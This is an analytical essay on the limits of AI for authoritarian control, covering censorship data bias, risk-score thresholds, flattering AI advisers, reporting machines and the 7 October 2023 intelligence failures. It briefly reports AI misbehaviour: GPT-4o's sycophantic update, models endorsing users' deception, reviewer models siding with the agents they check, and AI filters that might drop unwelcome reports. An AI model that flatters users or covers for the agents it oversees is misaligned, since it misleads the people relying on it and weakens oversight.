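People change what they say when they know a government is watching them. The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls the result the "authoritarian data problem". The more a government represses people, the less they reveal, and the less its AI can learn from what they write.

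Yang tested this on censorship, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo. He scored each post's political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. He found that AI became less accurate at censoring as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government needs it most. Training the AI on more posts of the same kind hardly helped, but adding posts from Twitter, where Chinese speakers could write more freely, made it more accurate.

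An example with invented figures shows why more data may not solve the problem. In a calm town, one person in ten hates the ruler, and in an angry town, half do. If a fifth of the ruler's opponents in each town said so online, the software would find 2 per cent of residents hostile in the calm town and 10 per cent in the angry one. But the ruler has sent extra police to the angry town, so its people are more afraid. If one opponent in a hundred speaks up in the calm town and one in a thousand in the angry town, the software will find 0.1 per cent of residents hostile in the calm town and 0.05 per cent in the angry one. It will rank the towns in the wrong order, and collecting ten times as many posts would make the figures more precise without correcting the ranking.

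In *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) is less hopeful than Yang about foreign data as a remedy. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, points out that people in China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western sites. He says this is one reason Chinese platforms still need human censors for doubtful cases.

Yang's experiment tested how well AI censors posts, not how well a ruler understands his country. Newer language models are also trained on far more text and are probably better at recognising puns. But no model can read an opinion that nobody has written down, as when people protesting against China's Covid lockdowns in November 2022 held up blank sheets of paper.

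Soldiers face a milder version of the same problem. People are careful about what they say to a patrol, but a soldier's mother speaks more freely when he comes home on leave.

### How software can confirm a ruler's mistakes

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can make dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions. It warns that AI can reinforce autocrats' "own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). This can happen because officials falsify figures that affect their careers, and software trained on those figures repeats the falsehoods. Software can also create evidence that seems to confirm its own mistakes.

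Suppose two districts have the same number of smugglers, but the police searched one more often last year and recorded 60 offences there and 40 in the other. Software that sends patrols where the most offences were recorded will send more to the first district. The patrols will find more smugglers there because they search there more often, and next year's records will show a wider gap. Farrell expects such feedback loops to be worse in dictatorships, where fewer people can openly criticise the results.

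He has since described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and credited Yang with the serious testing. The essay's comparison also needs a baseline, because rulers believed false figures long before computers. AI could make this problem better or worse depending on what it measures. A satellite can photograph a harvest without relying on a governor's report, but a system that estimates public loyalty depends on what people and officials choose to reveal. A ruler could therefore replace the corporal's report about the river more easily than a patrol's sense that a town was turning against him.

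### The calibration dilemma

Software that looks for plotters gives each person a risk score, and even if the scores are accurate, someone has to choose the score at which the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the ruler sets the threshold low, he arrests innocent people and makes enemies, but if he sets it high, he misses real plots.

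The difficulty is so great because plotters are rare. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are plotting. The figures below are invented to show how the choice works.

| Threshold | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: flags 99% of plotters and 5% of others | 99 | 1 | about 50,000 |
| Middle: flags 90% of plotters and 1% of others | 90 | 10 | about 10,000 |
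| High: flags 50% of plotters and 0.01% of others | 50 | 50 | about 100 |

At the middle threshold, fewer than one in a hundred people flagged is a plotter, so the police must either investigate thousands of loyal citizens or ignore most of the alarms.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the health code that China used during the pandemic. A phone app showed a green, yellow or red code, which determined whether the user could travel or enter public places. In 2022, depositors at failing rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to a protest over their frozen savings, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. The app enforced these red codes just as it enforced quarantine. The depositors' public complaints exposed the abuse, and the city of Zhengzhou later punished five officials.

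That November, the blank-paper protests spread through several cities, and on 7 December the government abruptly relaxed its Covid rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash". The label fits this case only loosely, because the lockdowns were also straining the economy and local government, and might have ended soon however they were enforced.

They also go too far when they say that better AI cannot solve the problem. A second, independent test with the same accuracy, applied to everyone flagged at the middle threshold, would clear all but about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people and still flag 81 of the 90 plotters. AI could do this checking cheaply, whereas human analysts would fall behind. But the two tests would have to make different mistakes, which they might not do if both rely on data from the same frightened population.

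Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they say that a regime can get better at identifying individuals while losing its sense of broad changes in society. A risk score can flag a thousand angry bank customers without showing that a bank has taken their money. In Iran, AI-driven cameras that identified women breaking the dress code did not stop millions of people from joining protests in January 2026. The government survived by shooting protesters, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The regime's men were willing to shoot, and silent machines would have done so at least as readily.

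### Advisers that flatter

A ruler with too many recordings to watch would probably ask an AI adviser to interpret them, and the adviser might tell him what he wanted to hear. Companies train chatbots partly on how people rate their answers, and people like answers that agree with them.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users found that it praised terrible ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good. It learned of its mistake quickly because ChatGPT had a huge number of users, many of whom posted the silliest answers online, whereas a ruler's private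 adviser would have only one user.

Myra Cheng and her colleagues tested eleven leading models in 2025 and found that they endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, participants who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted that model more than a franker one. A ruler who chose an AI adviser by talking to several would probably pick a flatterer.

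Newer models still have related faults, such as the tendency of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewers to side with the agents they were checking.

Censorship can also bias an AI adviser. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained software to represent the meaning of a word by the words that appear near it. They trained one version on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. Yang (2024) points out in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia about 1.3 million, so software trained on Chinese text will learn from much more censored material than uncensored. If a ruler asked such a system how his people felt about elections, the answer would partly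 reflect his own censorship.

However, a ruler can correct an AI adviser in ways that would not work on a minister. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, subordinates distort their reports only when they have some idea of what the boss thinks. A minister cannot forget the ruler's speeches, but the ruler could ask a fresh copy of the AI a question that did not reveal his view. He could have one copy argue for seizing the villages' grain and another argue against it. His engineers could also train the adviser on whether its forecasts came true instead of whether he liked them.

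These methods might well make an AI adviser more honest than a frightened courtier. But the ruler would have to want honesty enough to pay for it and put up with the answers. Some rulers do, as Stalin did before the battle of Kursk.

### Machines that obey but report

Engineers could build a machine that carried out every order and also reported problems, such as its roadblock stopping grain while the guns went past by river. The ruler would then get warnings without having to rely on soldiers who might refuse orders.

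Such a machine would have some advantages over the corporal. It would not exaggerate the danger to get a transfer, and it could answer follow-up questions at any hour. It would not be afraid to write the report, although its training might still make it flatter the reader.

The machine would need information about the purpose of its orders. If it had only the ruler's order to stop every lorry, and no information that he was looking for guns, it could report how many lorries it had stopped but not that the policy was failing. A ruler who was seizing grain partly to ruin landowners he hated might not want to put that purpose on record.

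A person or an AI would also have to choose which reports the ruler saw. If 100,000 machines each raised one concern a day and he had time to read 20, a filter would have to discard all but one in 5,000. Officials who ran the filter could remove whatever embarrassed them, much as Australian officials left the awkward part of the Robodebt scheme out of the proposal to cabinet. An AI filter might have learned to discard reports that annoyed the ruler.

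The ruler could get around the filter by reading 20 randomly chosen reports each day. If a problem appeared in one report in ten, he would have about an 88 per cent chance of seeing it that day (1 − 0.9²⁰). But he would see a problem that appeared in one report in a thousand only about one day in fifty, so he would still depend on the filter for rare but serious dangers, such as the capture of a single garrison. Sampling would work less well with human soldiers, because many would be afraid to write the truth.

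An official who disliked the reports, or an outsider who had taken control of the machines, could also easily switch off the reporting, and the ruler might take the silence as good news. Engineers could reduce this risk by making each machine send a regular message even when it had nothing to report. Anyone who controlled the machine could fake the message, but a missing message would reveal a simple fault or a crude attempt to silence the machine.

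### Why a dangerous refusal is persuasive

Critics of this middle position could reply that an objection is persuasive because it is dangerous to make. Economists call such an objection a costly signal. An officer is unlikely to risk prison for a lie, but a machine faces no punishment for reporting a problem, so the ruler may treat its report as routine.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to be failing or working. An officer will risk objecting 10 per cent of the time if it is failing and 1 per cent of the time if it is working. A machine ordered to report any sign of trouble will raise alarms more often in both cases.

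| Who might warn | Warns if policy is failing | Warns if policy is working | Chance it is failing after a warning | Chance it is failing after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who risks prison | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| Machine that reports every sign of trouble | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Machine with few false alarms | 90% | 1% | 99% | 9% |

A ruler would have good reason to pay more attention to the officer than to the first machine, because that machine raises too many false alarms. The second machine is in no more danger than the first, yet its warnings are more persuasive than the officer's, and unlike him it rarely misses a failing policy.

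The ruler would have to know which kind of machine he had. For smuggling, he could check hundreds of the machine's reports against what his patrols later found. He couldn't do this for a popular uprising or an invasion, which he might face only once. In those cases, the officer's willingness to go to prison would give the ruler reason to believe him even without a record of past warnings.

Refusal also gets a ruler's attention. He can leave a report unread, but he has to decide what to do about a regiment that won't leave its barracks. Engineers could imitate this by having the machines stop work until he answered an urgent warning, but that would give the machines a small power to refuse.

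However, danger to the speaker does not guarantee that a ruler will listen to him. Peng Dehuai and Xu Qinxian both took enormous risks by objecting, and their leaders concluded that they were disloyal. A human objector might be honest or preparing a coup. A ruler who was sure that no outsider had tampered with his machines would not have this suspicion about their reports, and he might accept bad news from them more easily.

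### The warnings before 7 October 2023

Israel's border with Gaza was close to a test of what happens when watchers can report but have no power to refuse. The army had built a fence with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, and young women doing their military service watched the screens. They could report what they saw, but their commanders decided how to respond.

On 7 October 2023, thousands of fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas broke through the fence or flew over it on hang gliders. DW reported that they knocked out surveillance cameras, overpowered hundreds of soldiers and met little resistance for hours. The New York Times reported soon afterwards that Hamas drones had also bombed the communications towers and remote-controlled guns. According to Israel National News, the attackers killed 53 soldiers at the Nahal Oz outpost, where many of the observers worked,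 and kidnapped ten others, seven of them observers.

Observers who survived told reporters they had spent months reporting that Hamas fighters were training and digging near the fence. Israel National News reported that an expert committee reviewing the army's own inquiries acknowledged that the observers had identified signs of enemy activity well before the war. One of the inquiries found that the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, did not interpret unusual movements there as preparations for an attack, according to Israel National News' *10/7 inquiries*.

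In 2022, the army had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack, which the army called Jericho Wall. In July 2023, according to The New York Times, an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel in the Gaza Division dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

The expert committee, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, surveyed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. According to its official summary, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the surprise "did not emerge from a vacuum or a lack of information". The intelligence could and should have led to an alert. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the army blamed a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas. Ynet reported that the inquiries also found intelligence failures at every level.

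This is evidence against the idea that reporting machines can replace soldiers who can refuse. The observers did roughly what such machines would do, and their commanders discounted their reports. The reports were routine, and until that October nothing on this scale had followed them. A commander who had sounded the alarm over every unusual movement would have exhausted his troops.

But it is less clear that a warning would have worked if the person giving it had risked more. The analyst argued openly with a senior officer and still failed to persuade him. The only duty the observers could have refused was watching their screens, and that would have left the border less protected. An officer who refused to let troops leave the border might have forced the generals to look at the evidence again, or they might have replaced him.

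The case is also an imperfect guide to a dictator's problem. Israel is a democracy, and its army was trying to detect a foreign attack, not judge one of its own policies. The army's inquiries did not examine the government, and in early 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was still resisting a wider commission of inquiry. As a result, much less is known about which warnings reached him.

AI might have combined the evidence better than the army's analysts did. Software could have compared the observers' reports with the Jericho Wall plan and shown how many of the plan's steps Hamas had rehearsed. But it would have sent the result to the same commanders, who had already misjudged Hamas.
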